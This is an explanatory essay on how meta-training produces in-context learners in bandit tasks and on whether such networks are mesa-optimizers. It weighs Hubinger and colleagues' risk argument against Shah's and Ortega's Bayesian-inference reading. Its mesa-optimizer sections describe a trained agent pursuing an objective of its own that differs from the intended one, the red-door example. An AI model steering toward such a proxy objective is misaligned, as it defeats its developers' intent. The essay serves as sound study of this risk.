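# In-context learners produced by training on changing tasks, and what they imply for AI services

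## Learning by changing weights and learning inside the activations

An in-context learner is a machine-learning model that gets better at a new task while its weights stay fixed. The improvement comes entirely from the inputs it has seen so far, its own earlier actions or predictions, and how they turned out. Researchers usually produce such a model by training one neural network on a long series of related tasks, which they call meta-training. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The resulting networks kept improving at unfamiliar tasks after training had stopped.

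People disagree about what these networks acquired, though both sides start from the same training procedure. Some think a second learning algorithm formed inside the network. This view is the starting point for worries about "mesa-optimizers" (trained models that search for outputs scoring well on an objective of their own). Others think the network uses its history to infer which kind of task it faces and acts accordingly. The answer also matters for AI services, because many of them train on data that keep changing.

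### Weights, activations and context

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of multiplication and addition, with simple nonlinear steps in between. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input, so they change with the input.

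In ordinary training, a network learns through changes to its weights. An algorithm compares the network's output with a target, or uses the reward it earned, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. Activations can store what a network has learned only if they persist from one input to the next. A recurrent network carries them forward by combining each new input with its hidden state, the activations left over from the previous step. Simple recurrent networks don't retain information for long, so both 2016 groups used designs that retain it better. Wang and colleagues used the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001) describes the LSTM as having memory cells in which a value circulates unchanged, with gates that learn when to let information in or out.

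Instead of carrying a hidden state from step to step, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps the earlier items of the sequence in a window and computes its activations from all of them each time it produces an output. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, lists the hidden state and the transformer's window as two forms of an agent's memory. The difference doesn't matter here, so "context" covers both and means whatever past inputs, actions and outcomes can still affect the next output. In *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), the context is plain text. A language model with frozen weights receives a written record of each earlier attempt at a task, followed by the reward that attempt earned.

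Definitions of in-context learning differ in how much they require. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) includes any sequence task in which earlier observations help with later outputs, even storing a vector at the first step and reproducing it after a delay. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter criterion, in-context improvement, which requires performance on the task to rise as relevant context accumulates. The second criterion is more useful here because a bandit experiment can measure it directly.

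### Bandits, regret and the hidden task

A bandit is a task of choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. The name comes from the slot machine, so the options are called "arms" and each choice is a "pull". The simplest version that Wang and colleagues used has two arms, which pay 1 with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and otherwise pay nothing. For each new bandit, they drew the two probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and held them constant for 100 pulls. The agent (the program that picks the arms) has to use some pulls to find out which arm is better, but each pull of the worse arm lowers its expected reward.

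Regret measures that cost. Write $\mu_a$ for the average payoff of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ for the average payoff of the best arm, and $a_t$ for the arm pulled at step $t$. The cumulative regret after $T$ pulls is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\right).$$

If the two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the agent's regret, whether or not that pull is rewarded. Once the agent finds the better arm and stays with it, its regret curve goes flat.

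In most tasks, unlike in a bandit, an action also changes the situation in which the agent acts next. Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule for choosing the starting state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A bandit is the special case with a single state, since pulling an arm doesn't change the machine.

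An agent that knew the rules of its particular process could choose well from the current state alone, but in meta-training it does not know them. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook delivered to a new home. The robot already has general cooking skill, but it has to discover where this household keeps its pots. The situation is partially observable, meaning that part of the true state is hidden from the agent. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) writes the full state as a pair, the current observation and the identity of the task, and the agent receives only the observation.

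Two robots standing at the same counter should act differently if one has already opened the left cupboard. The best policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) therefore depends on the history, or on a summary of it that loses nothing relevant. Beck and colleagues point out that one such summary is the probability of each possible task given everything the agent has seen so far. So any good policy that training finds for this problem must respond to its history, and this holds under both readings of the 2016 results.

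### The meta-training loop

The procedure of Wang and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Draw a task at random from the task distribution, that is, from the set of training tasks with a probability attached to each.
2. Reset the activations, so that nothing from the previous task remains in the hidden state.
3. Let the network act for $T$ steps. At every step its input includes the action it took last and the reward that followed, along with the current observation if the task has one.
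4. Adjust the weights so as to raise the total reward over the steps.
5. Go back to the first step with a new task, many thousands of times.
6. Freeze the weights and test the network on newly drawn tasks, resetting the activations before each one.

The hidden state at step $t$ is $h_t=f_\theta(h_{t-1},x_t,a_{t-1},r_{t-1})$, where $\theta$ denotes the weights, $x_t$ the observation, and $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ the previous action and reward. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize the expected sum of rewards across the distribution of tasks. For the two-armed bandit, Wang and colleagues trained the network for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each, then set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new bandits.

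The weights cannot simply store the answer because the better arm changes from task to task. The left arm is better in half of the bandits, so an agent that always pulled left would average 0.5 per pull. The better of two arms drawn this way averages two thirds, so this agent's regret would be about 17 over 100 pulls. To do better, an agent must base its choices on the results of earlier pulls, and with a reset before every task, it can hold that information only in its activations. Step 4, applied across many different bandits, favors any weights that produce an exploration rule, without anyone writing one into the network. The last reward has to be among the inputs for this to work, and when Wang and colleagues removed it, performance dropped to chance.

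Duan and colleagues changed where the reset falls. In Wang's loop every episode brings a new task and a blank hidden state. Duan and colleagues let the agent play several episodes of the same task in a row, a block that they call a trial, and carried the hidden state over from one episode to the next. Only a new trial wiped it. They also added an input that marks the end of an episode, and trained on the reward summed over the trial. Their maze task shows what this buys. The agent had two episodes in the same maze with the target in the same place, so exploring carefully in the first could pay off in the second. With a reset in between, the second episode would have started from nothing. For bandits the difference disappears, because Duan and colleagues counted each pull as an episode of its own. (The vocabulary is a trap for anyone reading the two papers side by side, since a "trial" in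 Wang's paper is a single pull.)

### Four pulls of a bandit

Suppose the network has finished meta-training and is given a new bandit. The left arm gives a reward with probability 0.3 and the right arm with probability 0.7. The table shows an invented but typical series of first pulls. Each estimate is the arm's rewards plus one, divided by its pulls plus two, which is what a statistician would compute after assuming at the start that all reward probabilities are equally likely.

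| Pull | Last action and reward fed in | Arm pulled, payoff | Estimates afterwards (left, right) | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | left, 0 | 0.33, 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 2 | left, 0 | right, 1 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 3 | right, 1 | right, 0 | 0.33, 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 4 | right, 0 | right, 1 | 0.33, 0.60 | 0.4 |

At pull 1 the network has weights $\theta$ and a blank hidden state, so its choice of the left arm is close to arbitrary. The left arm doesn't pay. At pull 2 the weights are still $\theta$, but the failure has changed the hidden state, and the same weights applied to this new state favour the right arm. That pull pays, which changes the hidden state again, and the network chooses right again at pull 3. This time the right arm doesn't pay, but it still has the better record. An agent that weighs its whole history therefore pulls right again at pull 4, whereas one that reacted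 only to the latest result would switch back to left.

The weights and the true payoff probabilities stay fixed throughout the four pulls, but the hidden state changes with each pull, which changes the probability of choosing each arm. A transformer instead keeps this history as a growing list in its context. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a context that starts empty and gains one state, action and reward per step while the policy's parameters stay fixed. Clearing the context or resetting the hidden state makes the next choice nearly arbitrary again, as it was on pull 1.

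The estimates column is for the reader. The network is not explicitly trained to compute those numbers, and the trace alone cannot show whether its hidden state contains anything like them.

The idea is much older than 2016. Cotter and Conwell proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* (1990) that a recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate a learning algorithm that changes weights. Younger, Conwell and Cotter gave a method for designing such networks in *Fixed-weight on-line learning* (1999). In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell trained one instead. Their LSTM received the previous correct answer as an extra input, and after training it could approximate a new quadratic function from about 35 examples. Wang and colleagues credit that work and use the last action and its reward instead of the correct answer.

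### Services, streams and three speeds of change

A service is an AI system built and deployed to do one bounded kind of task, such as flagging suspicious card payments. The data a service receives often change. A stream of data is nonstationary if its underlying rule changes over time. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) mentions shocks that permanently raise market prices, which would affect a service that forecasts a shop's sales. In an adversarial stream, someone who gains from the model's errors chooses part of the data. For example, spammers rewrite their emails until some get past the filter.

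Change can happen at three speeds, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a spam filter takes the last 200 messages to a mailbox as its context, and its owner retrains it once a month.

- Within one context, spammers might change their wording at message 120, so that the first 119 messages become a poor guide to the rest.
- Between training tasks, the rule differs from one mailbox to another but holds steady across the 200 messages from any one of them.
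- Between weight updates, a month goes by. Whatever shifts in that time, the weights cannot respond until the owner retrains.

The 2016 experiments mostly concern change between tasks. In the basic bandit of Wang and colleagues, the payoff probabilities stayed fixed for the 100 pulls of an episode and changed in the next episode. They also built "restless" bandits, in which the probabilities jumped in the middle of an episode, rarely in some episodes and often in others, and the input didn't indicate which kind of episode it was. Because this change happens within a context, the learner must be able to discard its earlier conclusions.

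The two groups updated the weights at different intervals. Duan and colleagues list a batch size of 250,000 for their bandits. If that counts pulls, each update pooled about 2,500 bandits of 100 pulls. In their first experiments, Wang and colleagues trained on stretches of 100 steps, exactly one bandit. In a later task with images, an episode could last 3,600 steps, so the weights presumably changed many times before the task did. Some of the improvement within a training episode could then come from the weight updates. When the weights are frozen for the test, any improvement within an episode must come from the activations.

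Whether a change happens within a context or between tasks depends on where the data is divided. Hochreiter and colleagues generated each training sequence from one function, so each function is a task. They also described the succession of functions as a very nonstationary time series. Their error plot, which spikes at each switch and then falls quickly, fits both descriptions equally well. An experimenter can place a reset at each switch, but a spam filter receives its messages in one continuous stream, and nothing marks the point where a new campaign begins and the old rule stops working.

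## The view that varied tasks produce a second learner

If a network with frozen weights gets better at a new bandit task, some process in its activations must be using past rewards to improve its choices. Wang and colleagues called this process "a second, quite separate RL procedure" (RL means reinforcement learning). On their account, the training algorithm produces a second learner, which can explore and learn in ways that the training algorithm doesn't.

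### Two learners and three conditions

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) built a theory of the brain on this idea, in which the dopamine system is the training algorithm and the prefrontal cortex is the network. They call the inner process a full reinforcement learning algorithm because it balances trying out arms against exploiting the best one so far, estimates how much reward to expect, and revises its policy as results come in.

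They also point to the learning rate, which sets how far one new result moves a learner. The training algorithm used a rate of 0.00005. The rate that described the trained network's choices was orders of magnitude larger, and it rose in periods when the payoff probabilities were shifting. The size of the gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training rate scales changes to weights, while the network's rate is roughly the fraction by which an estimate moves towards the latest reward. The rise in unstable periods is better evidence, because the weights did not change during the test, so the network must have been adjusting its own speed of learning.

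According to Wang and colleagues in the 2018 paper, three conditions are together sufficient for a second learner to form:

1. The system has memory. In their model this is a recurrent network that receives its past actions and rewards among its inputs.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights.
3. Training takes place on a series of related tasks instead of a single one.

Training can produce a second learner even if nobody intends it. In 2016, Wang and colleagues argued that other teams who trained networks with memory on navigation tasks had almost certainly produced such learners too. Their example was an agent in a maze whose layout stayed the same while the goal moved to a new place in each episode. The agent took about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time and about 30 for each later visit, while a network that saw only the current image got no faster between visits.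 The team that trained the agent had not interpreted this as meta-learning.

The experiments don't support calling the conditions "sufficient", though. In one task of the 2016 paper, the agent saw two unfamiliar images, one of which always gave a reward, and had to pick that one for the rest of the episode. All three conditions held, but 43% of the runs reached the highest possible score with the best training settings, and 26% did with a simpler network. The other runs may still have learned something within an episode, but the conditions clearly don't guarantee a good inner learner. The second condition isn't necessary either, since Hochreiter and colleagues got the same effect in 2001 by training on correct answers instead of rewards.

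### Mesa-optimizers

For AI safety researchers, the idea of a second learner connects to a danger that *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes in general terms. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent, the usual training method, is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones that do better on the training objective. A planning program is also an optimizer because it searches through plans.

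The network that training produces may sometimes be an optimizer itself. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta", and they call the training algorithm the base optimizer. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, and they warn against picturing a small agent inside it.

Something can serve a purpose without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching for a good shape. Hubinger and colleagues say the same is generally true of ordinary image classifiers, which are optimized by training but don't optimize anything themselves. Whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so two networks could behave identically even though only one of them is a mesa-optimizer.

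The danger comes from the mesa-objective, which a mesa-optimizer uses to score its own options. Programmers don't choose it. They choose the base objective, which training uses to score networks, and training only ensures that the two objectives lead to similar results on the training tasks. Suppose that training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks red things does just as well in training as one that seeks doors. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent that seeks red things will competently find its way to the furniture.

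### The argument from diverse environments

Hubinger and colleagues explain why training might produce a network that searches for good actions instead of one that relies on rules of thumb. They argue that training can do the work of finding good actions in advance, leaving the network with finely tuned rules of thumb, or the network can do that work each time it meets a situation. Rules of thumb are enough for tic-tac-toe, because a few simple ones give perfect play. For chess and Go, the best programs at the time combined trained rules of thumb with a hand-coded search through possible moves.

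In their toy model, the question is how to divide a budget of optimization power, measured in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidate policies, so ten bits narrow 1,024 candidates to one. The model has four quantities.

- $N$ is the number of different instances in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- $P$ is the optimization power that training applies in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
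- $x$ is the optimization power that the trained network applies by itself in each instance it meets.
- $f(x)$ is the part of $P$ that training must spend to produce a network capable of applying $x$.

The remainder, $P-f(x)$, goes into tuning the network's policy directly. Training has to spread this tuning over all $N$ instances, so each gets $\frac{P-f(x)}{N}$. The network, by contrast, can aim all of its own $x$ at the instance in front of it. If training settles on the division that gives each instance the most optimization power in total, the result is

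$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,$$

where $f(x)$ cannot exceed $P$.

If $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$, the best value is $x=N/2$, up to a limit of $x=10$, where producing the searching network uses up the whole budget. These numbers are an illustration and don't come from Hubinger and colleagues.

| Instances $N$ | Best $x$ | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total if $x=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
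| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With two instances, nearly all the optimization comes from tuning, and a network that searches gains almost nothing. With twenty, all of it comes from the network's own search, and the total is twice what tuning alone would give. One more bit of inner search helps in each of the $N$ instances, while one more bit of tuning gives each instance only $1/N$ of a bit. It is therefore worth building more search into the network until the next bit of search takes $N$ bits of training effort.

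Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifying assumptions, and they list several. $N$ is vague because one can divide the same environment into instances at different levels of detail. The computing power available at runtime limits $x$, whatever value the formula gives. In 2019, developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which Hubinger and colleagues thought generally favored tuned rules of thumb over search.

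They also assume that $f(x)$ hardly depends on $N$, reasoning that optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere. This assumption is questionable because good search procedures usually exploit the structure of the problems they face. For example, checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once is hard in general but easy when each condition involves only two variables. A network that searches well in a varied environment may therefore need to know a good deal about that environment, and training would have to use some of its optimization to instill that knowledge as well.

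The shape of $f$ matters too. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues note that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps. Suppose that in the illustration any search takes 25 bits to start, so that $f(x)=25+x^2$ for $x$ above zero. Search then helps only when $N$ is greater than 10. More variety still favors search, but at low variety training doesn't favor it at all.

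### Do the instances need completely different policies?

The conclusion depends most on the first assumption in the list, that each instance needs a wholly distinct policy. The best $x$ is much lower if half of the tuning helps in every instance and only the other half has to be split $N$ ways. With $P=100$, $f(x)=x^2$ and $N=20$, it drops from 10 to just under 1, and adding more instances never raises it above 1. This changed model is also crude, because the useful shared tuning would run out at some point and the remaining budget would have to go elsewhere.

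Wang and colleagues' tasks don't fit the assumption well. They call their training tasks "interrelated" and say the network learns efficiently because it exploits what the tasks share. In one set of bandits, the two payoff probabilities always added to 1, so pulling the left arm also gave evidence about the right arm. A network trained on these bandits did better on them than one trained on bandits with independent arms.

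Even in the basic bandit, where the arms are independent, $N$ is only 2. There are infinitely many pairs of payoff probabilities, but an agent that already knew which arm was better would need only two policies, "always left" and "always right". With $N$ this small, the toy model gives almost no reason for an inner learner to form, yet one formed. The toy model misses the reason because it assumes the network can recognize each instance it has been tuned for. In a bandit, the network cannot tell which policy applies until it has tried the arms. Training therefore rewards finding out which task this is, and critics of the second-learner view conclude that the network does no more than that.

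A second argument from Hubinger and colleagues suits these experiments better. Training methods tend to produce simple networks, and a procedure for finding good behavior can have a much shorter description than the behavior itself. A list of every turn in a long maze is long, whereas a general method for getting through mazes is short, so a strong enough bias toward simplicity could produce a general maze-solver even if training used only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues expect this effect to be strongest where tasks differ in detail but share high-level features. The budget argument, by contrast, needs tasks with little in common.

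A preference for fast networks, by contrast, favors stored rules of thumb over search, because search takes longer. Memory, the first of the three conditions, eases this time pressure. Besides storing evidence about the current task, it gives a search more time to run, because a recurrent network can save intermediate results and continue a computation at the next step. Because the budget argument depends on varied tasks, Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting each system to a narrow set of tasks as a possible precaution.

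### Why weight updates may not be enough

A reinforcement learning algorithm may build another learner inside the network it is training. This inner learner might be useful for several reasons, even though the outer algorithm already improves the policy from rewards, which makes the inner one look redundant.

First, an inner learner can adapt faster than the training algorithm. Training algorithms change weights in small steps because each result is noisy and the same weights have to work for every task. A bandit lasting 100 pulls ends long before these steps could add up to a preference for one arm. An inner learner can switch arms after a few failures, and it loses nothing by forgetting what it learned about those arms when the next bandit starts.

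Timing is another reason, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In the usual setup, the algorithm updates the weights only after an episode ends, so the update cannot improve the network's actions in that episode. But a programmer can have the algorithm update the weights after every pull, and an inner learner also has to wait for a reward before reacting to it. If both can respond between one pull and the next, the inner learner needs some other advantage.

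A likely reason is that weights are poorly suited to storing counts. To play a simple bandit well, an agent needs to track how often it has pulled each arm and how often each arm gave a reward. A recurrent network can store these counts in its hidden state and change them freely at each step. A weight update only moves the weights slightly in the direction suggested by the latest result, which may not correspond to adding one to a count.

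Specialization also helps, because the inner algorithm only has to work on problems like those in training, while the outer one has to work on almost any problem. Wang and colleagues' main argument for the method is that the learned procedure has built-in biases that suit the training tasks, so it can learn from fewer examples than a general-purpose algorithm. A learner trained on bandits whose payoff probabilities add up to 1 needs fewer pulls because every pull informs it about both arms. The same bias hurt performance when they tested such a learner on bandits with independent arms.

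Sparse rewards are another possible reason. If the outer reward comes rarely, a network might do better by generating its own signals of progress and learning from those in the meantime. This is the most speculative of the reasons and the only one that involves an objective inside the network. The others explain why a network would adapt quickly without assuming it has one. In a bandit, every pull gives a result, so a network has little need to generate its own rewards.

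### Learning in the activations and searching for an objective

Discussions of these results often conflate two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that the network learns in its activations. The second is that it is a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it searches through options according to an objective that it represents.

An agent can improve by using its context without comparing options or representing a goal. For example, an agent might play a two-armed bandit by repeating the last arm if it gave a reward and switching otherwise. If the arms give rewards with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, the agent picks the better arm half the time on its first pull and 70% of the time on every later pull. Conversely, a chess program may search through millions of positions for the one that scores best but learn nothing from one game to the next.

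Tests with frozen weights are relevant to the first claim but can't settle the second, because under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a system's behavior doesn't determine whether it is an optimizer. When Hubinger and colleagues discuss the 2016 experiments, they report that Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues *claim* to have produced networks with their own learning procedures. They consider this research the closest machine learning had come to mesa-optimizers, but they don't say it had produced one. They add that researchers would find it hard to tell whether a given model qualified, because neural networks are difficult to interpret and "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

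A learner can also appear to plan when it doesn't. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the network's choices followed a pattern that neuroscientists usually read as a sign of planning with a model of the task. Because the training algorithm did no planning, the pattern suggested that the inner learner had gained an ability the outer one lacked. But a learner that doesn't plan can produce the same pattern if it represents the situation in a suitable way, and Wang and colleagues suspected that their network did this.

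Some writers think the definition is too strict. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a site for research on AI alignment), distinguishes selection, which includes search, from control, which is closer to what a thermostat does in regulating a room's temperature. The essay treats both as meaningful kinds of optimization and notes that Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes control. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues more directly that the most useful definition of "mesa-optimizer" would not require explicit search. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger kept to the search-based definition and called optimization notoriously difficult to define.

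A broader definition would make it easier to count the networks of 2016 as mesa-optimizers, but it wouldn't make them more worrying. The red-door agent is a problem because it steers towards the wrong thing in a new setting, which depends on its having a stable objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, but concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. A network could therefore adapt very well within an episode and still have no goal that it would carry into a maze with blue doors.

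## The view that the network only infers from its history

The 2020 Alignment Forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* presented the work of Wang and colleagues as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization, drawing on an interview with one of the researchers. Readers voted it to the top of the forum. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, replied in the comments that the result was "extremely basic RL theory" and that nobody should have changed their mind because of it.

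Shah reasoned that because the task is hidden, a good bandit policy has to depend on its history, so it will naturally try the arms first and then settle on the better one. He compared this to a program that plays Pong by looking at where the ball is. The Pong program uses the current screen and the bandit agent uses its history, but both choose an action based on what they have observed.

Shah later argued that the best policy for these bandits has to keep track of past rewards, and that reinforcement learning tends to find a near-optimal policy for the problem it is applied to. In Shah's view, we should therefore expect the trained network to keep track of past rewards, and the experiments shouldn't change anyone's opinion about mesa-optimization.

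A network that searches and one that follows a well-tuned rule would both explore and then settle on an arm, so this behavior doesn't favor one explanation over the other. Shah thought the experiments were roughly zero evidence for "mesa-optimization" if the term means that the weights encode a search algorithm. If it only means that a trained policy can learn without weight updates, he couldn't imagine an intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning that failed to do so, so the experiments again gave him no reason to change his view.

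The second step is the weakest, and Shah himself said it has many caveats. Theory identifies the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it, and many runs on Wang and colleagues' image task fell short of it.

### Why the best predictor is a mixture

Shah's argument shows that a good policy must use its history. Ortega, Wang and colleagues had already worked out how the best policy does so in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). Three of them, Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and Matthew Botvinick, had also co-written the 2018 paper that proposed the second-learner view, so the two readings don't come from opposing camps.

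The analysis begins with prediction, which is simpler than a bandit because the network's outputs don't affect what it sees next. The trainer draws a task $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$, then draws a sequence of symbols $\tau$ from that task with probability $P(\tau\mid\theta)$. The network sees the symbols one at a time and never sees $\theta$. Before each symbol arrives, the network assigns a probability to every possible symbol.

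Training penalizes the network by the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5 and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities given to each symbol in a sequence $\tau$ gives $\pi(\tau)$, the probability that the predictor $\pi$ assigns to the whole sequence, so the losses add up to $-\log\pi(\tau)$.

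The best predictor is the one with the lowest average loss over all tasks and sequences:

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\,\bigl[-\log\pi(\tau)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets depends on the sequence but not on the task, because the predictor doesn't know the task. We can therefore add up over tasks first. Write $P(\tau)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)P(\tau\mid\theta)$ for the overall frequency of a sequence in training, and the average loss becomes

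$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\pi(\tau).$$

This is lowest when $\pi(\tau)=P(\tau)$ for every sequence. The amount by which $P$ does worse than another predictor $\pi$ is $\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{P(\tau)}$. Since $\log x$ is never more than $x-1$, this sum is at most $\sum_\tau\pi(\tau)-\sum_\tau P(\tau)$, which is at most zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

Statisticians call $P(\tau)$ a Bayesian mixture, because it blends the predictions of all the tasks in proportion to their prior probabilities. It may look like a fixed average that never learns, but its forecasts change as the symbols come in. The forecast for the next symbol $x_t$, given the symbols so far $x_{<t}$, is the probability of the longer sequence divided by the probability of the shorter one:

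$$\frac{P(x_{\le t})}{P(x_{<t})}=\sum_\theta\frac{P(\theta)P(x_{<t}\mid\theta)}{P(x_{<t})}\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}).$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction inside the sum is $P(\theta\mid x_{<t})$, the posterior probability of the task, meaning its probability after taking the evidence into account. The best forecast is therefore

$$\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}).$$

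Suppose the trainer uses only two tasks, equally often. In one, a coin lands heads with probability 0.3, and in the other, with probability 0.7. Before the first toss, the predictor's forecast for heads is 0.5. If the first toss is heads, the weight it gives the second coin rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the forecast rises to $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$. After another head, the weight is 0.84 and the forecast is 0.64. An observer who saw only the forecasts would say that the predictor was learning about the coin.

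### A coin of unknown bias

Now let the trainer draw each coin's probability of heads, $q$, evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1. The chance that a coin with bias $q$ produces a particular sequence of $n$ tosses with $h$ heads is $q^h(1-q)^{n-h}$. The posterior-weighted forecast averages $q$ over all coins, weighting each by that chance:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q^{h+1}(1-q)^{n-h}\,dq}{\int_0^1 q^{h}(1-q)^{n-h}\,dq}=\frac{(h+1)!\,(n-h)!\,/\,(n+2)!}{h!\,(n-h)!\,/\,(n+1)!}=\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

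After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the forecast is 8/12, or 0.667. It is slightly below the observed frequency of 0.7 because of the prior, whose influence fades as the tosses accumulate. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the forecast is 0.6996. The same formula produced the estimates for each arm in the earlier bandit trace.

The best forecast after the same ten tosses depends on the training coins. If nearly all of them were close to fair, as if each had already landed heads 50 times and tails 50 times, the best forecast after 7 heads in 10 would be 57/110, or 0.518.

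The network can learn to produce these numbers without being told Bayes' rule. If 11,000 coins are drawn from the even distribution and each is tossed eleven times, about 1,000 of them will show exactly seven heads in the first ten tosses, because every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally common. About 667 of those will land heads on the eleventh toss. A network that learns to match this frequency has learned the Bayesian forecast. Ortega and colleagues describe the training data as already filtered by Bayes' rule and the network as having "amortized" the inference, meaning that training does the inference in advance, so the network doesn't have to redo it for every new coin.

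The network also doesn't need to remember every toss, because the forecast depends only on the numbers of heads and tails. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 sequences but only eleven head counts. The two counts are a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant to the prediction. A head followed by a tail leaves the predictor in the same state as a tail followed by a head, so if we draw each pair of counts as a point and each toss as an arrow to the next point, we get a grid.

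Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM of 20 cells on coin sequences of length ten and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The plot closely resembled the grid, though they compared the two by eye. They caution that training doesn't force a network to find the smallest possible summary. Two networks that start from different random weights may organize their memories differently, and one may keep details it doesn't need. They also offer no guarantee for sequences longer than those in training, because the network then reaches memory states it has never been in.

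### What a task's prior probability costs the predictor

A predictor that doesn't know the task must do somewhat worse than one that does. The difference has a simple limit. The mixture is a sum over tasks, none of whose terms is negative, so it is at least as large as the term for the true task $\theta^*$:

$$\pi^*(x_{\le t})\ \ge\ P(\theta^*)\,P(x_{\le t}\mid\theta^*).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides and rearranging gives

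$$-\log\pi^*(x_{\le t})+\log P(x_{\le t}\mid\theta^*)\ \le\ \log\frac{1}{P(\theta^*)}.$$

The left side is the total extra loss compared with a forecaster who knew the task from the start. The right side doesn't depend on sequence length, so the average extra loss per prediction shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows.

If training used 1,000 equally likely tasks, the total extra loss on any of them is at most $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. Over 100 predictions, that is an average of at most 0.07 per prediction. For a task with a prior probability of one in a million, the limit would be 13.8. Making a task a thousand times rarer in training therefore raises its limit by only 6.9, but the extra loss on a task with prior probability zero has no limit.

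This form of the bound needs a list of separate tasks. In the coin example the biases form a continuous range, and each exact bias has prior probability zero, but a similar argument works. The mixture gives a particular sequence with $h$ heads in $n$ tosses the probability $\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{h}}$, where $\binom{n}{h}$ is the number of ways to order the heads and tails. Any single coin gives all of these orderings the same probability, so it can't give any of them more than $1/\binom{n}{h}$. The extra loss is therefore at most $\log(n+1)$, which is 4.6 after 100 tosses. This limit grows with the length of the sequence, but slowly enough that the average extra loss per toss still goes to zero.

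The bound also explains why Wang and colleagues got fast learning by training on related tasks. Training only on bandits whose payoff probabilities add up to 1 gives each of those bandits a higher prior and gives bandits with independent arms a lower one. A network trained this way did worse on the independent ones.

### From forecasts to choosing arms

A bandit agent has to act as well as predict, and the log-loss proof doesn't cover the 2016 networks, which were trained on reward. Ortega and colleagues extend the account to actions in two ways.

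In one training method, the trainer has an expert for each task who knows the task and acts optimally in it, and the network learns to predict the expert's action. Because the network doesn't know the task, it learns to weight the experts' actions by the posterior probability of each task. In a two-armed bandit, it pulls each arm with the probability that the arm is the better one. This strategy, called Thompson sampling, dates from 1933. It explores sensibly but doesn't maximize expected reward.

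The second way is closer to what Wang and Duan did. The network learns to maximize its total reward averaged over the training tasks. Since it isn't told which task it is in, its best policy is to choose the action with the highest expected total reward given its history, taking into account what each action might reveal about the task. This is the Bayes-optimal policy. Ortega and colleagues consider it far harder to learn than Thompson sampling, because nobody can show the network the right actions.

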